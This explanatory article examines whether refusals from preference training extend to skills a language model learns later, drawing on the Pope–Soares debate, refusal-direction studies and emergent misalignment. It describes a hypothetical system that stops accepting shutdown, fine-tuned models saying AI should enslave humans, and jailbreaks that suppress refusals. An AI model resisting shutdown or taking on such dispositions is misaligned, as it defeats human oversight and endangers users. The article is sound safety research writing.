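# Whether skills a language model gains after preference training escape that training

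## The argument that preference training covers only the skills a model already has

Developers teach a large language model to refuse harmful requests after it has gained most of its abilities, and often before it gains others. Researchers disagree about what happens to the refusals when the model later learns something new. On one view, they cover only what the model could already do when it learned to refuse.

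### The order of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the network predict the next word or word fragment across a large collection of web pages, books and code, and adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. Grammar, facts, arithmetic and a fair amount of programming help with prediction, so the network learns them without anyone setting out to teach them. The resulting base model will continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as a request for a soup recipe, since text of both kinds exists.

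Preference training comes next and includes any training that rewards answers that people prefer or that fit a written policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. Refusal fine-tuning is simpler still, because the developer just trains the model to reproduce written refusals to a list of harmful requests.

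After that, the developer may go back to adding abilities. Continual pretraining, or more next-word prediction on new text, can add a language. An extra network adds image input by converting pictures into a form the language model can process. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, improves reasoning. Practice on software tasks teaches tool use. Some developers also transfer a small model's preference training to a larger, more capable one. A later skill is an ability that the model lacked, or barely had, at the time of its preference training.

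Coverage is the extent to which trained refusals and values apply to a later skill without new preference training on that skill. A large laboratory can add that training in a final round, but the round can miss things. Anyone can also download an open chat model and teach it Tamil with text that contains no refusals.

### Learning and performance in a maze

The argument for expecting poor coverage relies on a distinction from animal psychology between learning something and showing it. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the standard demonstration in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a difficult maze, one trial a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 on.

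Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that if rats needed reward in order to learn, the late-fed group should have shown no improvement for ten days and then, from day 11, repeated the slow early progress of the group that always had food. In fact, both unfed groups made somewhat fewer wrong turns as the days went by. After only one meal, the late-fed rats did as well on day 12 as the rats that had eaten every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and Ormrod adds that they went on to do better. Tolman concluded that the rats had already known the layout but had lacked a reason to use it. He called this latent learning and proposed that reward affects performance rather than learning.

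Psychologists often present the result as the discovery of the distinction, as in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, but it calls for a little more caution. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed as an error the claim that such experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. He also rejected the claim that behaviorist theories cannot explain the results. Tolman and Honzik took two of the groups they compared from one study and the third from another. The experiment is therefore a good illustration of knowledge that does not show in behavior, but it is weak evidence that reward never teaches anything.

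In a language model, the layout of the maze corresponds to a skill, running straight to the goal box to expressing it, and the food to the preference reward. A base model may be able to produce a sound medical answer but seldom do so, because the web contains so many other ways to continue the text. After preference training it gives the sound answer much more often, though the comparisons contained far too little medicine to teach the subject. Training a model to refuse has the opposite effect. The network still contains the recipe a user asks for, but the model becomes unlikely to give it. The gate hypothesis is that preference training leaves skills intact and controls only when the model expresses them. Measurements are needed to determine whether anything inside a model resembles a gate.

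The analogy is imperfect, though, because Tolman and Honzik put food into a maze that the rats already knew, whereas a skill learned after preference training is more like a second maze. A closer experiment would feed rats at the end of maze A, let them explore maze B without food, and then check whether the habit from A had any effect in B. We can't tell from the 1930 data whether it would.

### The argument in steps

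Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model's skills come mostly from pretraining and later capability training, and only a little from preference training.
2. Preference training mostly adjusts how and when the model expresses skills it has.
3. Preference training can adjust the expression only of skills that the model exercised during that training.
4. The model did not exercise a later skill then, because it did not have it.
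5. So preference training does not cover later skills.

The opening claims are about degree, and they are plausible. A standard version of RLHF even has something like the second one built into its mathematics. The developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

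Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is an answer, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from just before this training. The KL term measures how far the new distribution of answers has drifted from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. On the prompts in $D$, the exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

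The ideal result under the formula reweights the answers the model could already give by how much people like them. An answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. Actual training only approximates this. A large enough reweighting can also make a very rare answer the usual one, which in practice may be hard to tell from teaching a skill. Still, "mostly adjusts expression" is a fair description of the ideal result.

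The flaw is in the third premise, which has two readings. On the narrow reading, the developer can compute a reward only for answers that the model gives or the training data contains, so training can directly target only those answers. That is true almost by definition. On the wide reading, training has no effect on behavior it did not directly target. The conclusion depends on the wide reading, which is false as a general statement about neural networks, since their usefulness depends on responding sensibly to inputs that were not in the training set. A learned rule can generalize, so training may cover a skill that it did not exercise.

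The formula shows the same thing, since it averages only over prompts in $D$. For a prompt in a language the model cannot yet read, the objective neither requires a refusal nor rules one out. The model's later behavior on that prompt depends on side effects of the training, since the developer changed the weights to fix behavior on $D$ and the same weights will process the new prompt.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse several thousand requests for help with hurting people, all in English. At least two rules fit that data. The model might have learned to refuse requests that contain certain kinds of English wording, or to refuse any request for help with hurting someone, whatever its form. Both rules lead to the same behavior on every training example, so the reward is the same for both. If the model later learns Tamil, only the second rule will cover harmful requests in Tamil,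 once the model understands the language well enough to recognize what they are for.

The gate hypothesis, on which the argument seems mostly to rest, does not settle whether later skills escape preference training. A gate that responds to the meaning of a request will stop a later skill as well as an old one, provided that requests involving the later skill reach the same internal representation of meaning. Even if preference training adds no skills, it could still cover every skill the model gains later. For the argument to hold, what the network learned must also be narrow, and establishing that takes experiments.

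In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described a related problem, which they named "mismatched generalization". In this case, the model already has an ability from pretraining, but safety training fails to extend to it.

### A chatbot that learns to design proteins

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a long reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Pope argued in part that new ways of making models more capable have usually worked well with the existing ways of aligning them. Where they don't, he expected "ordinary engineering challenges" rather than a general collapse.

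A commenter objected with the example of a language model that gains the ability to design proteins after developers add a suitable dataset. Existing techniques had made a chatbot helpful, harmless and honest, by which the commenter meant that it did not accidentally offend its users. The commenter asked whether the same techniques would also keep a "biologist-bot" from accidentally killing patients. The commenter thought that new capabilities bring new alignment problems, and that a technique will not transfer easily unless it addresses the underlying problem.

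Pope answered that the objection could mean two things. If it was about whether RLHF can be used on new skills, he thought it obviously could, since a developer can run it on the model's biological outputs, just as on its chat, as long as someone can build a preference model for them. But that would be new preference training, so his point has no bearing on whether the earlier training covers skills the model gains later.

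In the other meaning, which is the one that matters here, the developer does RLHF on language only, then adds biology and does nothing more. Pope was much less confident about this case. He called the result "variable" and said it would depend on the details of the RLHF and on how the model connects language with biology. If the model emitted protein sequences with no language involved, he could easily see language-only RLHF having little effect on them.

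But a capable system would probably alternate between the two, planning in words what it wants a protein for and then writing the sequence. Pope expected RLHF to constrain the words. From there he argued by cases:

- If the words do not correctly describe the sequences, the constraint on the words does not reach the sequences. But then the model cannot use its ability to plan in words to make better use of its biology either, and Pope presumed that language was much the better medium for planning.
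- If the words do correctly describe the sequences, the model can plan its biology in language, and the constraint on the language also constrains the biology.

The argument is neat because the same connection that would make a new skill dangerous, by letting the model put it to sophisticated use, would also bring the skill under the model's existing training. The argument also replaces a blanket answer with a condition one can check.

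The argument is open to several objections. A correct description can be incomplete. "A small protein that binds this receptor" may be accurate but omit that binding the receptor stops the heart, and a model that refuses only when the text shows harm would then have no reason to refuse. The argument also assumes that preference training constrains a model's own working notes, when much of that training rewarded final answers to a user. Finally, a model might be very good at sequences while its verbal plans are vague or partly wrong. The cases are therefore the ends of a scale, and a system between them could plan well enough to be useful but describe its products too loosely for preference training to constrain it.

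The reply also doesn't match the objection, in which the commenter's bot kills patients by accident. A model with excellent values and a perfect connection between words and molecules could still do that if it were wrong about toxicology. Refusals and values affect what a model will try to do, and coverage concerns only that. Making a model competent enough not to hurt people by mistake is a separate task.

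The argument still supports the prediction that preference training should cover a later skill well where the skill relies on the kind of language used in that training, and less well where the skill can bypass it. Pope did not test this, but it could reasonably be tested on languages, images, reasoning and tool use, which differ a good deal in how much of the work passes through ordinary text.

### Why Soares expects alignment to fall behind

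The commenter pointed to an earlier essay by Nate Soares, who makes the more general and much more pessimistic claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment does. He argues that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", a low point toward which many paths lead. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every fact about counting apples. Training that is slightly off still ends up in roughly the same place. What the system uses its abilities for is, he says, a "free parameter", and nothing pulls its objectives as strongly toward the ones its developers intended.

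Soares imagines a team that trains a system to avoid a certain error of judgment and to let its operators shut it down. In his scenario, when the system becomes far more capable, it still avoids the error because accurate judgment is useful everywhere, but it stops accepting shutdown because being shut down would interfere with nearly any goal. His main analogy is evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, yet humans invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction.

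Pope thinks we can learn roughly nothing from the analogy with evolution. Evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and built-in rewards, and each brain then formed its own values, whereas gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) acts directly on the values and thinking of the system it trains. He also expects what a model learns to reflect its data, and human text contains many examples of people acting on human values. For these reasons, and because of the track record of past advances, he doubts that alignment will fail to extend to a new capability.

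Experiments on today's models can settle only part of this. Soares is talking about systems that work well enough very far outside their training to threaten the world, and he wrote in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would not count for much either way. Whether a model keeps refusing after it learns Tamil would therefore neither refute him nor prove him right. Such a result can test the more modest argument in numbered steps, which does not rely on dangerous autonomy and, if it holds, should apply to a chatbot that learns a new language.

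### Coverage gap and erosion

If a model becomes less safe after someone adds a skill, two different things could have happened, and a single before-and-after number does not separate them.

The basic measurement is the unsafe rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. (Papers often call it the attack success rate, even where nobody is attacking anything.) Take three such rates: $U_{\text{old, before}}$, for a skill the model had all along, before the later training; $U_{\text{old, after}}$, for that same skill afterwards; and $U_{\text{later, after}}$, for the later skill. Then

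$$\text{erosion} = U_{\text{old, after}} - U_{\text{old, before}}$$

$$\text{coverage gap} = U_{\text{later, after}} - U_{\text{old, after}}$$

Erosion means the later training weakened the model's refusals and values even for things it could always do. A coverage gap means the model still behaves well when it uses its old skills but worse when it uses the later one. Only a coverage gap is evidence for the argument about later skills, because erosion is a form of forgetting and could occur even if the later training taught the model nothing new.

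In a hypothetical example, an English chat model answers 4% of harmful requests. After continual pretraining in Tamil, it answers 10% of them in English and 25% in Tamil. The 6-point rise in English is erosion, and the 15-point difference between Tamil and English is the coverage gap. An experimenter who compared only the original English figure with the later Tamil figure would report a 21-point rise, and might attribute all of it to refusals that failed to transfer.

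The gap can mislead in the other direction too. If the Tamil training had broken the model's refusals so that it answered 80% of harmful requests in both languages, the coverage gap would be zero despite the poor coverage. A small gap is reassuring only when the old-skill rate is still low.

Erosion and coverage gaps have different remedies. If later training erodes a model's refusals, the developer can try mixing the old refusal examples into that training, or changing the weights less. If the refusals are intact but do not cover a new skill, the developer probably needs to add preference training on that skill.

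### What a fair test needs

The later skill has to be absent, or nearly absent, at the time of preference training. This is hard to arrange because "English" pretraining data also contains scraps of many other languages, along with worked solutions, computer logs and descriptions of pictures. If the model already knew some Tamil, preference training may have shaped its Tamil directly, and good behavior in Tamil afterwards would not show that the training had generalized. So the experimenter should measure the skill before adding it. The experimenter should also check the later training data, because text written by another chatbot often contains that chatbot's refusals, and a model that learns from it is in effect getting new preference training.

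The test must also try the same harmful requests in an old skill before and after the later training. Without this check, researchers can't tell a coverage gap from erosion. The requests for the old and later skills should match in content as closely as possible, because mild requests in English and severe ones in Tamil would produce a difference unrelated to the order of training.

Finally, there should be a comparison model that had no preference training but went through the same later training, because a low unsafe rate can have other causes. A model with poor Tamil may answer a harmful request with nonsense, which a grader will probably count as safe, and some base models decline some requests because their training text contains many refusals. The invented model answers 25% of harmful requests in Tamil. If the comparison model answers 65%, preference training in English has lowered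 the Tamil rate by 40 points, which is substantial coverage even with a 15-point gap between Tamil and English. If the comparison model also answers 25%, the English training has had no measurable effect in Tamil, and the low rate has another cause.

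## What preference training changes inside a model

The gate hypothesis is a claim about a network's internals, so researchers can test it by comparing a model before and after preference training. Two findings from 2024 did much to popularize it. Later work mostly supports the claim that the old skills survive, but suggests the gate is more spread out and varies more between models than early accounts indicated.

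### Toxic text that a model can still write

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. GPT-2 is a small, older model that only continues text and was never taught to refuse, so the study covered swearing and insults rather than harmful requests. The researchers generated 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia, each with one ordinary continuation and one steered toward abuse, and trained the model to prefer the ordinary one. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little loss in general writing quality.

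They then looked for the cause in the model's MLPs. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. An MLP adds the following to the model's running representation $x$ of the text:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i\cdot x).$$

Neuron $i$ has a pattern $k_i$ that determines how strongly it responds to $x$, and a vector $v_i$ that it contributes in proportion to that response, $m_i$. Some of these vectors make an insult more likely as the next word. Lee and colleagues identified 128 of them and found that DPO had barely changed them or any other set of weights in the model. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after DPO, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, stayed above 0.99 throughout. But many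 tiny changes across the network had shifted $x$ so that it matched the toxic neurons' patterns less well, and $m_i$ fell. The model now bypassed these neurons, but could still write toxic text if something activated them again.

That is close to a literal gate. But Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. They set groups of neurons in the original model to their activity levels after DPO and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved away from toxicity and the others moved toward it, partly cancelling the improvement.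 Adjusting all the neurons that moved away from toxicity reproduced at least 85% of DPO's reduction in every model.

So the ability to write abuse survives, as the gate hypothesis predicts, but no single part of the network is the gate. This matters for later skills because continual pretraining also changes weights throughout the network and could accidentally upset the balance of small shifts from preference training. This would be erosion, because the same balance also protects the model's original skills.

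### A shared signal for refusal

The other 2024 finding comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi and colleagues. In each chat model they examined, one direction largely controlled refusal. A direction is a pattern across the thousands of numbers in a model's representation, and it can be present more or less strongly. The models seldom refused when the researchers removed this direction, and they refused harmless requests when the researchers strengthened it. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) dispute the geometry and argue for a cone that contains several independent directions, though even such a cone is a small part of the whole space.

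The finding broadly supports the gate hypothesis, because the model evidently still has the knowledge it needs to answer when it refuses. It also suggests that refusals to help with poison and with burglary use much the same signal. A skill learned later would then not need its own refusal signal, only something to trigger the existing one. We can't identify that trigger from the direction alone.

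Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, studied which weights carry refusal by copying weights from a safety-trained model, RealSafe-R1-7B, into the model it was made from. They tested the hybrids on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, all of which the safety-trained model refused and the original answered. Copying only the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals, while copying only the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11, out of 28, made the most difference, as they did in a second pair of models. But the MLP weights also carried over a tendency to refuse harmless prompts (11 of 30), and adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals. Refusal is therefore concentrated in some parts of the model, but those parts interact, so copying them does not transfer it cleanly.

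### Refusals that exist before preference training

Base models refuse some harmful requests even before safety training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B-v0.1 on a set of harmful questions. In each model, they found that these refusals depended on a refusal circuit, a set of neurons with less than 1% of the parameters. When they disabled the circuit, the models almost stopped refusing, and the unsafe rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from between 33% and 48% to about 90%. Disabling the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The circuit on its own also refused every harmful question in the test, but this is weaker evidence, because a fragment that could write only refusals would do the same.

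If this is right, a model learns to refuse during pretraining, and preference training makes it refuse more often. That agrees with the second premise of the numbered argument. It also gives some reason to hope for coverage, because a habit learned from a huge variety of text may apply more broadly than the few thousand examples that later strengthen it.

Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit in Llama-3-8B while they trained the model to refuse. The overlap between circuits at successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints, which they interpret as gradual drift. But independent searches at a single checkpoint found equally effective circuits that overlapped by only 26%. A network evidently has many equivalent sets of neurons, so some of the drift may come from the search moving between them.

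They then tried safety training that changed only the circuit. With DPO, this cut Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate on HarmBench from 50% to 0.6%, compared with 17% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model's score on a broad test of knowledge stayed at about 65%. A developer can therefore train refusal with almost no change to the weights that other skills use, which is good evidence for the gate hypothesis. The choice of neurons also matters. DPO on the same number of randomly chosen neurons left an unsafe rate of 6.9% in Llama and 38% in Mistral, compared with 0.6% and 8% for the circuit. In Qwen both versions reached 0%, but in a further comparison with four runs of each, the circuit did better on average in all three models.

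The new refusals did not extend equally to all harmful requests. When the researchers trained the Llama circuit on written refusals instead of preference pairs, its unsafe rate on HarmBench fell from 50% to 6%. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, a test set that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones in similar wording, it fell only from 64.5% to 62%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals did better there but still left the rate at 50.5%. The two test sets differ in more than wording, so the levels aren't directly comparable. Still, a large improvement on one set barely carried over to the other, even though both used English, which the model already understood well. Refusals would have to generalize further than that to cover a skill the model gained later.

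### Refusal as a stock phrase

Part of the reason may be what models learn to say when they refuse. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected answers from two chat models to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with the same few words about being unable to provide information. Zhang and colleagues call such behavior an outlier, meaning that the model gives nearly the same answer whatever the details of the request, and that the answer is unlike its usual writing.

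They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and, for comparison, with a fixed sentence unrelated to refusing. It learned both within about 100 training steps and used both on harmful requests it had not seen in training. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is fitting a string rather than learning a policy. The result also shows that, although the response was narrow, its trigger generalized at least within one dataset, even when the response was meaningless.

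They addressed this by training on answers that explain why the particular request is harmful and suggest something else. These answers were much closer to what the model already tended to write. In a test on four prompts, the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly training acts to change the weights, was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string and 7.3 for an explanatory answer written for the prompt.

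Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 more harmless examples to find out which kind of refusal lasts longer. The share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully changed as follows.

| Model | After fixed refusals | After further training | After explanatory answers | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
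| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

The models trained on explanations ended up safer in all three cases, but mostly because they started out safer. Their rise in harmful answers was clearly smaller only in Llama (26 points against 38). It was about the same in Mistral and slightly larger in Qwen. The comparison is a little unfair to the explanations because the models with fixed refusals had less room to get worse, but the evidence that natural-sounding refusals resist erosion is still weaker than the final rates suggest. Everyday instruction data, which was not meant to teach a new skill, was enough to undo much of the safety training. Erosion is therefore the first explanation to suspect when a model gives more harmful answers after someone adds a language or a tool.

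### Different training, different refusals

Preference training covers several methods, which don't all change a model in the same way. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, took the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways. The first was plain fine-tuning on good answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

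In each cell below, the first number is the unsafe rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes disguised ones. The second is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Base model | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% / 6.0% | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
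| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% / 0.4% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% / 17.2% | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

In all three base models, the refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but built up gradually through the network after training with reasoning. The methods also left different weaknesses. Plain fine-tuning left Llama and Gemma vulnerable to role-play and similar reframings, while Qwen had more trouble with encoded requests.

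The comparison is imperfect because the methods used different training data. The two fine-tuning methods used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts, but ORPO needed preference pairs and used 11,179 prompts built from safety data. Some of ORPO's low unsafe rate may come from that data. Even so, whether preference training covers later skills can differ from one kind of preference training to another. Two models with similar unsafe rates could behave quite differently after learning the same new skill.

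### A disposition that spreads across skills

The evidence so far concerns refusals and rude words, which a gate could control without affecting the model's other behavior. The results in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) are harder to explain with a narrow gate. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

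On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers chose in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better estimate of how common the behavior was. The later *Nature* version (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports rates as high as 50% in some newer models.

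When the user in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same code but stayed well behaved elsewhere. The code itself was therefore not the cause of the misbehavior elsewhere. The model seems to have generalized from what the training implied about the assistant, roughly that it secretly harms its users. A question about ruling the world has almost no wording in common with a request for a Python function, so the most likely explanation is a disposition that many skills share. Researchers have since reported similar effects from training models to cheat on their tasks. If preference training also sets a shared disposition, it could affect skills that it never exercised.

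The insecure-code experiment does not show that preference training covers skills a model learns later. The model could already discuss politics and give advice before it saw any insecure code, so the bad conduct spread among skills it already had. A test of coverage would need to train the disposition first and the skill afterwards. Good conduct also may not spread as easily as bad conduct, and 6,000 examples were enough to damage the good conduct that OpenAI's much larger training had produced. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, which suggests that a model's values can change while most of its refusals remain, so a later skill might be covered by one and not the other.

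### What the gate reads

Whether a later skill triggers a refusal depends on what the refusal responds to. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. They studied Llama-2-chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B at the last word fragment of the user's request and at the end of the fixed markers that chat software adds after it.

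The informative cases were the models' mistakes, when they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Even in these cases, the models' representations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. After the markers, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. The models had in some sense represented whether the request was harmful but did not act accordingly.

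To test whether these representations affect behavior, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. When they strengthened the harmfulness direction, the models tended to answer that it could. When they strengthened the refusal direction, the models still tended to answer "No." Although "No" could also be the start of a refusal, the two directions had different effects. They also found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harmfulness.

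This gives two predictions for later skills. Suppose that the chance of a refusal depends on the model's own judgment of harm, $h$, and on surface features of the request, $s$, such as certain English words or a familiar format:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(a\,h + b\,s - c).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the training data, harmful requests nearly always have both features ($h = s = 1$) and ordinary requests have neither. Training therefore makes $a + b$ large compared with $c$, but does not favor any particular split between $a$ and $b$. If $c = 4$ and $a + b = 8$, the model will refuse 98% of harmful requests like those in its training and 2% of ordinary ones, whatever the split.

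A later skill brings harmful requests without the familiar surface, so $s$ drops to 0.

- If the gate reads the model's judgment of harm ($a = 8$, $b = 0$), it refuses 98% of these requests once the model fully understands their effects. With half that understanding ($h = 0.5$), it refuses 50%. Coverage should therefore improve as the model gets better at the skill.
- If the gate mostly reads surface form ($a = 2$, $b = 6$), it refuses only 12% even with full understanding. Getting better at the skill makes the model more dangerous, because its answers become more useful while its refusals hardly increase.

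The numbers are invented and a real network is messier, but experiments can detect the difference between the predictions. The same formula also suggests a check that needs no new skill. A harmless request that sounds dangerous has $h = 0$ and $s = 1$, so refusing it suggests a large $b$. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning raised Llama's refusal rate on such prompts from 6% to 60%, so by this measure its gate depends heavily on surface form. Gemma trained with reasoning refused only 0.8% of them and still had a fairly low unsafe rate. Llama might instead have misjudged the prompts as harmful, but Zhao and colleagues' results count somewhat against that, because the harmless XSTest prompts that their models wrongly refused were represented internally as harmless. It would be worth testing whether safety training also covers later skills better in models that seldom refuse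 such prompts.

Refusal that depends on a model's judgment of harm can also fail. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more uniform. A model that designs proteins might create a kind of danger for which it has no harmfulness representation yet, so no judgment of harm would trigger a refusal, even if the connection between the two were perfect. Even a correct judgment doesn't guarantee refusal, since reasoning models sometimes recognize harm and help anyway.

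### Training that selects a policy without changing it

The division between $a$ and $b$ is one way in which training can leave later behavior undecided. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small and very clear example of another. (A version for an ICLR 2026 workshop has the title *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*.) They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with its own way of behaving in each situation:

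$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x), \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

In this idealized model, training can change only the weights $w_i$, through the numbers $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training tasks and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture, following the gradient gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Preference training gives more weight to policies that do better than average on the training tasks and less weight to the others. A policy's behavior on other tasks doesn't affect how much weight it gains, but the model also acquires the winning policy's behavior on those tasks.

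The experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, and multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label A or B. The researchers first trained the model to imitate two characters about equally often. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on A questions only. The model then behaved like Alice almost all the time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had lost little of the knowledge it needed for B. Rewarding correct answers on B questions instead had the opposite effect. The pattern also held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

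Another version had labels for the years 2024 to 2027 and policies that each answer questions up to a certain year and refuse later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the model answer them, and then training on 2026 questions made it answer those. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who checked only the year just trained on would have seen a success each time.

Barzdukas and colleagues put these policies into the model on purpose, and they present the results as proof that such failures are possible, not that ordinary models work this way. The refusals here are also failures to help, so the experiments don't directly test harmful requests. But the mathematics also applies to refusal training in English, where a rule about wording and a rule about harm can fit the training equally well. The researchers prove that when two policies are equally good and no other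 is better, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead during training. In a model of this kind, the outcome would therefore depend on which rule pretraining had favored. If it had favored the rule about wording, more refusal training in English would only strengthen that rule, and harmful requests in Tamil would still get through.

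## A language learned after preference training in English

Developers who want a chatbot in a language other than English often take an open English model and train it further on text in that language. The argument about later skills concerns cases where preference training in English comes first and the new language comes afterwards. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a Traditional Chinese chatbot without collecting Chinese preference data. They used LLaMA-2, a family of open models that Meta released both as base models and as preference-trained chat models. They gave the base model and the chat model the same Chinese training, so their results also test whether English preference training covers a language learned later.

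### Preference training as a list of changes

The main experiments used the version of LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights. Meta made the chat model by fine-tuning the base model and then applying RLHF, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Huang and colleagues subtracted the base weights from the chat weights and called the result the chat vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

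Separately, they put the base model through continual pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports and similar sources. This gave the weights $\theta_{\text{CP}}$. Then they added the chat vector, with no further training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{CP}} + \tau.$$

Now let $\delta$ be the change that the Chinese text made to the base model, so that $\theta_{\text{CP}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \delta$. Then

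$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \delta + \tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \delta.$$

The new model is therefore LLaMA-2-chat plus a Chinese update learned on the base model. The more obvious method is to train the chat model itself on Chinese text, which gives $\theta_{\text{chat}} + \delta'$, where $\delta'$ is a different update. Training the chat model on news and government reports may erode its refusals, but the training that produced $\delta$ could not have pushed it toward eroding them, because the base model had no preference training to undo.

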